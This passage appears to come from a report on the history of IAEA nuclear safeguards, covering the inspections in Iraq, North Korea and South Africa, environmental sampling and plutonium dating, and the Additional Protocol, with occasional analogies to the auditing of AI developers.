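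The model agreement left the deadline for reporting new plants to more detailed arrangements with each state, whose standard wording required the design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. When the war began, Ash Sharqat, Al Furat and Al Atheer were well advanced but did not yet contain nuclear material, so Iraq had no firm duty to report them. Iraq did break its agreement by concealing Al Jesira and Tarmiya, which were already operating with nuclear material. An earlier deadline would not have stopped Iraq from concealing plants, but anyone who found an unreported plant half built would then have had evidence of a violation, and Iraq could not have replied that it meant to declare the plant later. The IAEA's Board was able to change the standard wording in 1992 without a new agreement.

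Much of Iraq's programme stayed hidden because neither Iraq nor its suppliers had to report equipment to the IAEA. Parties to the NPT may sell specialised nuclear equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if the material it processes will be under safeguards. Iraq had promised to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, so exporting governments presumed that this condition would be met, and the agreement did not require them to tell the IAEA about the sales. Iraq bought centrifuge parts, power supplies for its calutrons, and designs and equipment for Al Jesira from abroad. It also did not have to report its own workshops for magnets and centrifuge rotors, because they handled no nuclear material.

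A reporting rule would have helped only with equipment that the sellers recognised as nuclear. According to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the technical head of the Iraqi programme, took care to hide the purpose of what he bought for EMIS.

The IAEA could also have done more with the powers it had. It could recheck the design of a declared plant at any time, but rarely did. It did not systematically study the press and other open sources, which according to Baute contained quite a lot about Iraq by the late 1980s. This is harder to excuse than not demanding a special inspection, because the agency needed a compelling case before it could confront a member state but needed no one's permission to read published material. Press reports might not have led inspectors to Tarmiya, but they could have prompted questions about the other three-quarters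 of Tuwaitha.

Some governments knew more than the press. In the year before the war, they were tracking and intercepting purchases for Iraq's secret centrifuge programme, and at least one suspected Tarmiya. None of them gave the IAEA evidence that identified a site. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the evidence about purchases may not have pointed to particular places in Iraq, in which case the agency could not have acted on it. They also doubt that a tip about Tarmiya would have justified a special inspection a year earlier. The agency needed both better intelligence and easier access, and the inspectors' experience in May 1991 shows that access alone was not enough.

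Baute blames the whole international community for the most basic mistake, believing that states would keep their promises under the NPT. As an IAEA official, he had some reason to spread the blame, but Rosenthal and colleagues, writing for the US Department of Energy, also describe a complacent view that safeguards need only cover declared material. The people who designed the system in 1970 and 1971 had expected a cheating state to have secret plants, so the complacency probably grew later, as inspectors visited declared sites year after year and found the accounts in order.

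## Testing whether a declaration is complete

Soon after the discoveries in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea accepted comprehensive safeguards, in September 1991 and April 1992 respectively. Both had already run nuclear plants for years without inspectors. Each sent the IAEA an initial report of the material it held. To check whether the report was complete, inspectors had to reconstruct what the plants had produced, using evidence that nobody had prepared for them, such as dust, waste and old operating logs.

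### What inspectors can learn from dust

In Iraq in 1991, the IAEA had learned to use dust as evidence. At one bombed facility, inspectors could not take their usual samples, so they wiped the damaged equipment with cotton towels. According to the IAEA, the towels picked up uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched. *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (IAEA Bulletin, 2002) reports that some samples from Iraq contained so little uranium-235 that only electromagnetic separation could have produced them. Together with the photographs of the magnets, these results made Iraq's denials very hard to maintain.

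*Environmental sampling* works because every industrial process releases some of its material. Even the best filters only reduce the amount, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study for the US Congress. Inspectors can sample soil, water or plants, but inside a building they usually wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth 10 cm square. They take several of these *swipes* in each place and bag them separately.

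In *bulk analysis*, the laboratory dissolves a whole swipe and measures the average composition of the uranium or plutonium on it. In *particle analysis*, which costs much more, it examines single specks about a thousandth of a millimetre across. A plutonium speck of that size weighs a few trillionths of a gram but still contains about ten billion atoms.

Averaging a sample can hide the evidence inspectors are looking for. Suppose a plant claims to make only 4% enriched uranium, and a swipe picks up a thousand particles at 4% and one of the same size at 90%. The average is 4.1%, close to what the plant declared, but the 90% particle needs an explanation. Analysts can work out from individual particles how enriched the uranium is, what process was used, and whether it has been in a reactor. They can also estimate the age of plutonium.

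The method is so sensitive that false leads are a constant risk. Wind can carry particles a long way, a dirty trowel can transfer them from one sample to the next, and fallout from old bomb tests is still detectable. A particle of highly enriched uranium proves that someone enriched uranium, but not that they did it in the building where the particle was found. The IAEA therefore prepares its swipe kits in a clean room and sends samples to more than one laboratory. It hides blank swipes and swipes with known contents among the samples to catch laboratories that report false positives or miss material. If a result contradicts a declaration, the agency repeats the analysis or takes new swipes before drawing a conclusion.

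After Iraq, the IAEA tested sampling at enrichment plants, reactors, reprocessing plants and research centres in countries that cooperated. The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1995 that sampling could greatly improve the detection of hidden work at declared sites, but that monitoring the air over whole countries would be very expensive. That year the Board accepted sampling in places inspectors could already enter, and the IAEA has since collected about 15,000 samples in 84 countries. Inspectors can learn much more from the buildings they visit by taking swipes, but swipes help them much less to find a distant plant that nobody has told them about.

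### North Korea's single campaign

North Korea's initial report, of 4 May 1992, included a small reactor at Yongbyon and a nearby "Radiochemical Laboratory". The laboratory was an unfinished reprocessing plant, six storeys high and 180 metres long. North Korean officials said that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods. They declared that the rods had contained about 130 g of plutonium, and that workers had recovered about 90 g and lost the rest in the waste and equipment (Albright, 1994, *North Korean Plutonium Production*). The recovered plutonium was about 1% of a significant quantity.

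Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and took swipes in and around the plant's *glove boxes*, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. North Korea had no duty to allow the swipes. Former inspectors recall in the PNNL interviews that it agreed because it did not know what a laboratory could learn from them. Inspectors can't count on that again, because every government now knows what swipes can reveal.

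### How to date plutonium

Plutonium from a reactor includes a little plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows how long ago someone last purified the plutonium. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is:

ratio = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The formula ignores the decay of americium, which is too slow to matter here. The ratio is about 0.05 after one year, 0.10 after two and 0.16 after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in the spring of 1990, all swipes analysed in mid-1992 should have shown a ratio of about 0.10. A ratio of 0.05 would suggest separation in 1991, and 0.16 would suggest 1989.

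According to Albright, the IAEA's measurements fitted separations in all three years. (Albright's formula uses an older half-life of 13.2 years, but this changes the date of a two-year-old sample by only about two months.) Examining individual particles as well as whole swipes was important because a swipe with equal amounts of plutonium from 1989 and 1991 would have an average ratio of about 0.10, the same ratio expected from North Korea's account.

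One good technical objection was that the operators had cleaned the glove boxes with solvents, which might have removed more of one element than the other and so distorted the dates. The IAEA checked this with samples from nearby areas where nobody had used solvents and found the same kind of inconsistency.

The dates were therefore strong evidence against the claim of a single campaign, but they did not prove that North Korea had hidden any plutonium. In principle, it could have separated the same 90 g in three small batches and misreported when it did so.

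### The waste that did not match

Comparing the declared plutonium with the declared waste gave better evidence of missing plutonium. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium. If the declared plutonium and waste had come from the same rods, the traces of plutonium in the waste should have had the same share of plutonium-240 as the declared plutonium, but the shares differed.

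Some of the waste must therefore have come from other fuel, whose plutonium the inspectors had not seen. The declared plutonium must also have left waste that they had not seen. In his April 1993 briefing to the UN Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that do not match, which means there should be two more gloves somewhere.

North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. It also said that the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation of the fuel. Albright reports that some US and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the measurements from the glove boxes. North Korea provided few operating records to support its account.

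The samples showed that there had been other fuel, but the IAEA could not tell from them how much plutonium was missing, because a ratio is the same in a drop of waste as in a full tank. The inspectors considered two explanations. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from its old research reactor than it admitted, which would have yielded at most a few tens of grams. Or it might have taken many more rods from the Yongbyon reactor, which could have yielded kilograms.

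Albright estimated how much plutonium North Korea could have separated in the worst case. The reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, long enough to unload perhaps 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel. At 0.27 to 0.30 kg of plutonium per tonne, that fuel would have contained roughly 7 to 14 kg. Recovering 90% of the plutonium would have given North Korea 6 to 13 kg, possibly enough for one or two bombs. The plausible range ran from about 0.1 kg to 13 kg, and the laboratory results could not narrow it.

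### Two hidden waste sites

Inspectors could use the missing waste to narrow the range. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but Blix told the Security Council that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The waste from separating plutonium on a large scale needs a proper storage site, so it is harder to hide than the plutonium itself, which can be put almost anywhere.

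US satellite photographs showed two likely sites near the reprocessing plant. One was an outdoor store with the same layout as a waste site at Tuwaitha in Iraq. In later pictures, earth, trees and shrubs covered it, and the road to it had disappeared. The other was a building about 50 metres long. Early photographs showed two storeys, but later ones showed only one because someone had piled earth around the lower floor. The early pictures also showed trenches, possibly for pipes, between the building and the plant.

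IAEA officials had already been inside that building on 14 September 1992, before they saw the photographs. North Korea had invited them that May to visit any site they liked. They found one storey with some military equipment in it. As at Tarmiya, access was of limited use because they did not know what to look for. They had no reason to suspect a basement and no instruments that could have found one.

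When the agency asked to return to sample the lower floor, North Korea withdrew its invitation. It said that both sites were military and objected to the agency's use of information from a third party. The agency answered that its own samples had first cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore information about where the missing waste might be (IAEA, *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1993). This reply was strong because the case for access did not rest on American photographs alone.

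On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of the two sites, and North Korea refused. The Board examined the photographs in a closed session, and according to Rosenthal and colleagues, the images left members in stunned silence. On 25 February the Board called on North Korea to grant access. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, but it suspended the withdrawal in June, shortly before it would have taken effect.

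On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The Board based the finding on North Korea's refusal of access, and added that the agency could not verify that no diversion had taken place. It did not claim to have proved that North Korea had hidden plutonium. If the rules had required that proof, North Korea could have blocked the finding by keeping the sites closed.

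The IAEA had one more chance to learn the amount of plutonium. If the reactor still contained its original fuel from 1986, as North Korea claimed, North Korea could not have taken kilograms of plutonium out of it. The IAEA wanted to measure a few hundred of the roughly 7,700 rods, chosen from known positions in the core. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without the agreed checks, and much faster than it had said it would. It offered to let the IAEA choose rods from the storage pond afterwards, but by then nobody could tell where in the reactor each rod had been. On 2 June the IAEA announced that it was too late to select the rods it needed. *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) states that the agency never verified the initial report.

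### South Africa opens its records

South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh. It dismantled them and melted down the uranium just before it signed its safeguards agreement. Its initial report included the uranium but did not mention the weapons. Rosenthal and colleagues think South Africa arguably did not have to mention them, provided it had kept no weapons and no undeclared material. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to check whether the report was complete.

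All the highly enriched uranium had come from one pilot plant, so the inspectors tried to account for the uranium-235 that had passed through it over its whole life. The amount that went in with the natural uranium should equal the amount in the enriched product plus the amount left in the depleted uranium. If South Africa had kept some of the product without declaring it, the declared outputs would add up to less than the input.

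The safeguards agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many of its records went back to the mid-1970s. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how the team checked some of them at random and studied periods when output had changed. The team also compared the declared production with the plant's logs and electricity use, much as an AI auditor might compare a developer's account of a training run with a data centre's power records. In the PNNL interviews, inspectors recall recalculating 15 years of operations with hand calculators. They also had laboratories in several countries date samples of the paper and ink. One inspector never doubted the records, because each operator had habits that would have been very hard to fake.

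The books still didn't balance. The plant's staff had carefully measured the valuable enriched uranium but not the depleted uranium, which they considered almost worthless. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) gives a figure of about 370,000 kg of depleted uranium, with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456% and a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. Multiplying the quantity by the error gives an uncertainty of about 263 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Cochran estimated the actual discrepancy at around 100 kg. Measurement error could easily explain it, but so could the theft of enough uranium for several bombs.

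In September 1992 the IAEA reported the discrepancy and wrote that it had found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete. Its team had also followed a tip to Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari Desert, where it saw a workshop with a concrete floor. The team took environmental samples and found no sign of a nuclear test. No test had taken place, but the concrete hid a shaft that South Africa had dug in the 1970s for testing a nuclear device. Sampling could not reveal the shaft's purpose, because South Africa had abandoned the site before bringing any nuclear material there.

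On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme. Demetrius Perricos, a leader of the team, says in the PNNL interviews that if de Klerk had not done so, the inspectors would have had to raise the matter themselves, because South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. Rosenthal and colleagues believe that the agency's questions contributed to de Klerk's decision. But the 1992 report contains no hint of a weapons programme, so it is hard to judge how close the inspectors were to exposing it.

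South Africa then let the IAEA team visit any site and interview the people who had run the programme. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the team traced the weapons uranium from the enrichment plant to the arms manufacturer and back. It compared the serial numbers on surviving parts with the logbooks for each bomb. It also reviewed the pilot plant's start-ups, shutdowns and chemical losses, which explained much of the discrepancy. As a second check, the team used the operating records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, and the declared amount was consistent with the result.

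Even this account was incomplete. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices. South Africa had withheld the shipping papers for some imports to protect its suppliers. It had also finished destroying most of the secret weapons documents on 23 March, the day before the announcement. The agency concluded only that it was "reasonable" to consider the enriched uranium consistent with the records.

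### Why the two cases ended differently

South Africa's discrepancy was initially much larger than any estimate of North Korea's missing plutonium, even after accounting for a bomb needing more uranium than plutonium. But the IAEA accepted South Africa's declaration and reported North Korea to the Security Council. South Africa's discrepancy shrank as inspectors saw more records and sites. In North Korea, the main inconsistencies remained after further samples and discussions, and the government closed off the places where inspectors might have resolved them.

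A government's willingness to keep answering questions is a reason to trust it more, but a government that is cheating could cooperate on everything except what it is hiding. The dated paper, the electricity records and the calculation of the plant's capacity were stronger evidence than South Africa's cooperation because they would have been hard to falsify consistently.

Showing that a declaration was wrong also took less evidence than supporting one. A few swipes and waste samples were enough to show that North Korea's account was wrong. Inspectors needed thousands of records to support South Africa's account, and they still could not rule out a small hidden stock. They would have needed the waste or the fuel rods to work out how much North Korea had left out, and North Korea controlled both.

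## Gaining wider access through the Additional Protocol

The IAEA could not rely on invitations like those from South Africa and North Korea, so between 1991 and 1997 its member states worked out wider rights of access, which each state could then accept or refuse.

### What the Board could change at once

The IAEA's staff began with powers the agency already had, because the Board could act on those without a new agreement. In November 1991 they asked the Board to confirm that special inspections could cover undeclared places as well as declared ones. They also proposed a small unit to look for signs of hidden work in inspection results, scientific journals, export data and any intelligence governments shared.

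In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections, but said it expected them only "on rare occasions". Rosenthal and colleagues point out that this could mean either that the Board thought violations would be rare or that the agency should use the power only as a last resort. The decision also did not mention intelligence from governments. Germany and Belgium objected, and Germany's representative said the Director General had a responsibility to use all the information he had, whatever its source. The omission did little harm, because a year later the Board was studying American satellite photographs of North Korea.

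The staff also wanted governments to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Germany and Canada replied that it was hard to know so early which details would matter, and India thought such details trivial and expensive to collect. Argentina and Brazil suggested reporting in stages, and the Board adopted a version of this. A state now reports a new plant when it decides to build one. It sends a full description at least 180 days before construction starts, and another at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives. Iraq had faced only the last of these deadlines. But the Board could only call on states to accept the new wording, and each state then had to change its own arrangements with the agency.

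Trade reporting was more contentious. In January 1992 the staff proposed that states report exports, imports and production of both nuclear material and sensitive equipment. Inspectors would then check that the equipment had arrived and that its owners were using it as declared. The United States, Russia and China doubted that the checks would justify their cost. By February 1993 the proposal had been reduced to a voluntary scheme with no extra inspection rights. States would report exports and imports of nuclear material, but only exports of equipment.

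### Programme 93+2

In April 1993 the agency's standing group of outside safeguards experts recommended further measures, including environmental sampling, systematic use of public information, and visits to suspicious sites modelled on those in the new Chemical Weapons Convention. Germany worried that the IAEA would start to look like an "international police force". The agency set up *Programme 93+2* to find out whether the measures would work, what they would cost and whether they were lawful. The programme was to start in 1993 and deliver proposals about two years later.

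The IAEA had a duty to check that states' declarations were complete, which arguably implied the powers it needed to do so. Spain leaned towards this view in March 1995 and suggested that the Board might issue an interpretation of the existing agreements. Egypt wanted a narrow reading. The agency's staff answered that each safeguards agreement had two parties, so the IAEA could not decide alone what the agreement meant. States could volunteer more access but could also withdraw it.

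The staff therefore divided the measures into two parts. Part 1 needed no new authority and included sampling wherever inspectors could already go, remote monitoring, satellite images, and unannounced routine inspections at the agreed points. The Board let this work begin in June 1995. Part 2 contained everything that needed a state's new consent, above all access beyond the agreed points and information about work that involved no nuclear material.

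Because of this division, a long dispute over Part 2 could not delay Part 1. But asking for new powers also had a drawback. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that having a separate protocol implies, politically if not legally, that the agency lacks these powers in any state that has not accepted the protocol. AI auditors face the same choice. If they ask a developer to amend a contract so that they can examine internal models, they will find it harder to argue later that the original contract already allowed this.

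In June 1996, after twelve hours of debate, the Board gave a draft protocol to a committee open to all member states. The United States thought the committee unnecessary after five years of discussion. The committee met from July 1996 to April 1997, and the Board approved its text unchanged on 15 May 1997. On 23 September, Australia became the first country to sign a protocol, according to the introductory note to the IAEA's *International Atomic Energy Agency Draft Model Protocol* (1997).

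### What states must declare

Under the 1972 model agreement, a state mainly reports its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. A state that accepts the *Additional Protocol* (INFCIRC/540) must also declare:

- every building on the site of a nuclear facility, with its use and contents
- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, if the government funds, authorises or controls it
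- workshops that make any of 15 kinds of specialised equipment or material, including centrifuges and electromagnetic separators
- uranium mines, ore-processing plants, and larger stocks of uranium that is too impure for full safeguards
- larger amounts of material exempted from safeguards, and some waste
- exports of specialised nuclear equipment
- approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

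Governments must submit their first declaration within 180 days after the protocol takes effect. They then send most updates once a year and export reports every three months. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) provides a common layout for these submissions.

Private companies posed a problem that had hardly arisen with nuclear plants, which governments already regulate closely. Germany argued that it had no legal means to make every private laboratory report its research. For private work on enrichment, reprocessing and certain wastes, the committee settled on requiring states only to make "every reasonable effort" to supply the information. The chairman insisted that this was a serious obligation, while Mexico thought it might create loopholes. States do not have to report other private research that involves no nuclear material, such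 as reactor design.

### Where inspectors may go, and why

The protocol calls its visits *complementary access* to distinguish them from the inspections that check the accounts. The committee disagreed most basically about what should justify a visit. Japan and Brazil wanted visits only when the agency had a question or had found an inconsistency in a declaration, and Brazil wanted the inconsistency to be "significant". Australia, Sweden and others replied that this would defeat the purpose. They had a strong case, because inspectors who need a specific question before they can visit can find only what someone already suspects. At Tuwaitha, for example, inspectors had no firm information about the buildings they never entered.

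The final text treats places differently according to whether they hold nuclear material.

| Place | What justifies a visit |
|---|---|
| Any building on the site of a nuclear facility, and other declared places with nuclear material, including mines | No question needed. Inspectors select places to check that nothing is undeclared |
| Decommissioned facilities | Confirming that they are still out of use |
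| Declared workshops and laboratories without nuclear material | A question or inconsistency about the declaration |
| Anywhere else in the country | A question or inconsistency. Inspectors start with environmental samples |

The agency must not check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", terms the committee never defined. Rosenthal and colleagues infer that inspectors should not treat the visits like the statistical checks they make on every material balance. This leaves the agency free to concentrate on places that look odd, but it also prevents anyone from calculating a detection rate for the visits, which inspectors can do for a store of sealed containers.

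Inspectors must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice that states their reasons and what they intend to do. If they are already inspecting a nuclear site and want to see another building there, they need to give only two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. Iraq would have found it very difficult to clear out a hall of calutrons in two hours.

A state may ask for *managed access*, which means arranging a visit so that inspectors can answer their question without seeing unrelated secrets. The protocol allows this to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety or physical security requirements, or to withhold information that could help someone else build a weapon. Staff might, for example, cover a control panel or switch off a screen. The arrangements must still let inspectors do what is needed to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared material or activities.

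The protocol also distinguishes two kinds of environmental sampling. *Location-specific* sampling means taking dust, soil, water or air at one named place and its immediate surroundings. In *wide-area* sampling, inspectors would collect samples at many points across a region to look for a plant whose location they do not know. Although this method is the best suited to finding such a plant, the protocol left its approval for later. The agency may use it only after the Board has approved it and its procedures, and after consulting the state.

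### One visit, from question to answer

Suppose a state has declared no enrichment work. Another government reports that one of its companies has sold an engineering firm in that state 200 frequency converters designed to drive centrifuges. The state's declaration does not mention the firm.

The IAEA first asks the importing state to confirm the delivery. It must then let the state explain the mismatch before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The state replies that the firm uses the converters in textile machinery. That is possible but odd for converters of this design, so the agency sends a written request for access, and inspectors arrive the next day. Government officials may accompany the inspectors as long as they do not delay them.

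The firm does not want outsiders to see a new loom it is developing, so its staff cover the machine with a sheet. The inspectors accept this because they can still take swipe samples from the floor, the benches and the ventilation ducts. The laboratories find no enriched uranium, but engineers can test centrifuges for years without putting uranium in them. When samples leave the question open, the protocol lets inspectors look around and measure radiation at the same place. They go back and find 120 converters running looms. Nobody can show them the other 80, so the agency can now ask specifically where those are.

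Within 60 days of each visit, the IAEA must tell the state what it did, and it must report its results within 30 days of establishing them. If the state had been unable to open the workshop, for instance because its laws protected private property, it would have had to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way, perhaps by letting inspectors take samples next door. If it had simply refused, the agency could have taken the matter to the Board.

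### Which gaps the reforms closed

The next table sets the changes of 1992 to 1997 against the reasons why inspectors missed Iraq's programme.

| Reason for the miss | What changed | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors could routinely enter only agreed points | They may enter any building on a nuclear site, and other places if they have a question | They still need a reason to visit a distant site such as Tarmiya |
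| Some uranium was too impure for full safeguards, or exempt | States declare mines, ore plants and larger stocks | Inspectors do not get detailed accounts of it |
| States could report new plants late | States report a plant when they decide to build it | Each state had to accept the new deadlines |
| Nobody had to report equipment | States declare exports and some manufacturing | Imports, dual-use goods and weapon research |
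| The IAEA left powers unused | The Board reaffirmed them | The agency still has to use them |
| Governments kept evidence to themselves | The IAEA asks for it and uses it | Governments have no duty to share it |
| People trusted NPT members' promises | The Board endorsed checks of completeness in 1995 | Complacency could return |

The improvement is greatest at declared sites. Under the protocol, Iraq would have had to list every building at Tuwaitha, and inspectors could have entered any of them. Iraq would also have had to declare the ore plant at Al Qaim and its centrifuge workshops. A government with a secret programme would probably omit such places, but each omission would be a violation, even if the building contained no uranium.

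The gaps in the equipment rules resulted from bargaining. States report their exports of specialised equipment but not their imports, although the IAEA can ask a buyer to confirm a particular delivery. Routine reports from both buyer and seller would have let the agency check one against the other. Iraq seems to have reported its uranium purchases more carefully when the seller also reported them. Exports from a country without a protocol may go unreported. The negotiators also gave up systematic checks on whether exported equipment had reached its declared user.

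*Dual-use* goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, also disappeared from the text. The United States wanted states to report on fields such as advanced lasers and high explosives, and an informal draft of November 1995 asked for information on trade in dual-use equipment. Belgium had warned early on that keeping such a list would take a high level of technical expertise. The final lists contain no dual-use goods and nothing specific to building the weapon. Under these lists, Iraq's purchasing agents, who disguised what their orders were for, could have kept many of those orders out of the reports, and Iraq would not have had to declare its work on explosives at Al Atheer.

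### Objections, and why governments agreed anyway

Developing countries feared that the agency would pay for the new measures with money meant for technical assistance. In response, Hans Blix asked how much states were prepared to pay for confidence that nobody was secretly building a bomb. The expert group had suggested that inspectors could visit used fuel less often if the agency became better at detecting hidden reprocessing plants. This would save money, but Iraq's crash programme of 1990 had depended on long gaps between inspections of its reactor fuel.

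Countries with large industries worried about protecting their secrets. Brazil said that one of its nuclear installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, and that no country would accept inspections of them all. The IAEA's staff answered that they did not expect to ask for access to manufacturers' premises. This calmed the debate, but Rosenthal and colleagues warn that promising to use a power rarely can make it hard to use at all. Canada and New Zealand gave a better reply, which was that stronger safeguards would help industry by giving buyers and sellers of nuclear goods more confidence in each other. Managed access and the "every reasonable effort" clauses addressed most of the remaining concerns.

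Governments complained most often about unequal burdens. When the Board discussed the draft in June 1996, 28 of the 32 governments that spoke asked whether the protocol would apply to everyone. Germany and Japan would have to open their industries to inspectors, but the five nuclear-weapon states, which were urging them to do so, would not have to. In May 1997, before the Board voted, each of the five said which measures it would accept. The United States offered everything except information and places of direct national security significance. Britain and France accepted measures connected with their dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states, including some access for inspectors. Russia and China offered similar measures, but without access for inspectors.

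These offers could not reveal a secret weapons programme in countries that openly had nuclear weapons, although their export reports could help expose one elsewhere. Their main value was political. Rosenthal and colleagues think the Board could not have reached a consensus without them. Cuba, India and Pakistan, which were outside the NPT at the time, still insisted that the protocol did not concern them.

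The same review credits American leadership above all. It cites the German researcher Oliver Meier, who says Germany stalled until President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl. The US Department of Energy paid for the review, so some praise for Washington is to be expected, but Meier's account is outside support for that praise. The review also credits Blix's persistence, the agency's technical work, and the willingness of states that wanted cheap safeguards to compromise with those that wanted strong ones.

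Reform was also easier because Iraq had just lost a war and could not influence the agency's deliberations, North Korea kept attention on the danger, and South Africa, China and France had recently joined the NPT. Iraq's weakness may be the hardest of these conditions to repeat. A reform that follows a violation by a powerful member, or by one with powerful allies, would have to overcome opposition from a government with strong reasons to obstruct it.

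### Why special inspections are still rare

The Additional Protocol left the IAEA's older right to special inspections in place. The IAEA had carried out only one before the North Korean case, which Romania had requested to clear up what a previous government had done. It then sought a second in North Korea, which refused.

Germany argued in 1995 that special inspections were already an effective tool and that the agency mainly needed a new "safeguards culture" to use them. This was legally reasonable, because the right to special inspections extends to any place in the country. But by requesting one, the agency shows publicly that it does not believe a member state. The Director General must convince a Board of 35 governments that the inspection is justified, and usually cannot get the best evidence until inspectors have access to the site. If the state still refuses, the Board can report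 it to the Security Council, but inspectors remain outside. When the agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea, the country announced that it would leave the NPT.

Complementary access avoids much of this. Inspectors can ask to see a building on a nuclear site without suspecting anyone, and even a visit elsewhere begins with a question about the state's declaration. The more often they make such requests, the less each one looks like an accusation. But the agency has no such right in states without the protocol, so a special inspection is the only way to reach an undeclared site there unless the government cooperates voluntarily.

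### Who has accepted the protocol

By March 2009, 85 non-nuclear-weapon states had adopted an Additional Protocol. The Congressional Research Service (2017) counted 148 countries that had signed one by October 2017, but signing alone does not bring a protocol into force. The European Union's figures for 2025 imply that 138 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force, which leaves roughly 44 states with a comprehensive agreement but without a protocol in force. Including the five nuclear-weapon states, which have their own versions, at least 143 states have a protocol in force.

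Most of the states outside the Additional Protocol have little for inspectors to see. In 2009, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, only six non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT had more than one nuclear facility but no protocol: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Objections that some of them raised during the negotiations help explain why they stayed out. Algeria complained that developing countries would again bear most of the burden of new constraints. Egypt wanted the rules to apply to every state, including those outside the NPT, one of which is its neighbour Israel.

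Brazil objected to the protocol's access rules and vague definitions, and to the exposure of its private suppliers. It also proposed that, to avoid discrimination, no state's protocol should take effect until 50 or 60 states had concluded one. By 2009 more states than that had joined and Brazil still had not, so unequal treatment cannot have been its only reason for staying out.

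## Judging a state from all the available information

Inspectors who may visit almost any building in a country still need to know which one to choose. Before a visit, IAEA staff compare everything they know about a state and look for inconsistencies. The agency has put much more effort into this work since the 1990s, and its staff wrote the first of these state evaluations in 1995.

### Where the information comes from

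The agency has a *state evaluation group* for every state with a safeguards agreement. A country officer leads each group, which includes specialists in the kinds of nuclear work the state does. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the group draws on the state's own reports, the agency's inspections and laboratory results, and other sources such as satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and tips from governments.

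States supply the largest share of the information. In 2014 the IAEA was receiving about 700,000 accounting entries a year and some 2,100 declarations under Additional Protocols. Much of the checking is simple matching. If one country reports shipping uranium to another, the second should report receiving it, and two countries that run a joint research project should both declare it. Some hospital radiotherapy machines contain depleted uranium as shielding, so staff also compare a state's declared stock with the agency's directory of radiotherapy centres. They look for buildings that appear in satellite images but not on the declared site map, and for published experiments with nuclear material that the state never listed.

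A mismatch may simply result from an arithmetic error or a mislabelled sample. Staff check for such mistakes and then ask the state to explain.

In 1993 the agency depended on American photographs of North Korea, and North Korea objected to them because they were American. The agency now buys images from commercial companies. It acquired 556 in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Analysts compare images of the same site from different dates, and vapour from a cooling tower can help them estimate how much a plant is producing.

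Governments also send the agency about 150 reports a year on sales they have refused. These reports can show what somebody in another country was trying to buy, including goods that no state has to declare. Tips based on intelligence are a very small part of the total, and the IAEA found some of them accurate and others not credible. Its staff first assess whether a tip is credible and relevant, and if they follow it up, they start by raising it with the state concerned. This gives states some protection against false accusations. But governments may report on their rivals and keep quiet about their allies, and the agency cannot correct for tips it never receives.

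### The open-source database

Analysts collect public information in a database called the Open Source Information System. Its software searches the web for keywords connected with nuclear technology and gathers news reports, government publications, company announcements, journal articles, social media posts and videos. New items arrive twice a day. The software labels each one with the country, facility and stage of nuclear work it seems to concern, and predicts how relevant it is. Krawec (2026) describes this system in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* and proposes a similar public database for AI.

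An analyst then keeps or discards each item and corrects the labels. Each analyst is responsible for a set of countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day on this. The groups use the collected items in their yearly reviews.

Parada and colleagues point out that a keyword search finds only documents that contain the expected words, so it may miss researchers who describe sensitive work in unusual terms. They also warn that a government could use AI to fake satellite images, either to hide its own work or to incriminate another state. Faked images are not new; a Swedish state agency once edited aerial photographs to show trees and fields in place of a government organisation's headquarters. Repetition can also mislead analysts, because ten articles about a suspicious building may all come from one leak.

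### Listing the routes to weapon material

From the late 1980s, inspectors followed the *Safeguards Criteria*, which set out how often and how thoroughly to check each type of facility and material. The criteria were based on the assumption that any state might be able to make a weapon, so they took little account of a country's other nuclear capabilities. A research reactor in a country with no other nuclear industry needed much the same checks as one in a country with many enrichment experts. The criteria also listed the checks without explaining their purpose, and the IAEA acknowledged that its staff had come to focus on completing the list.

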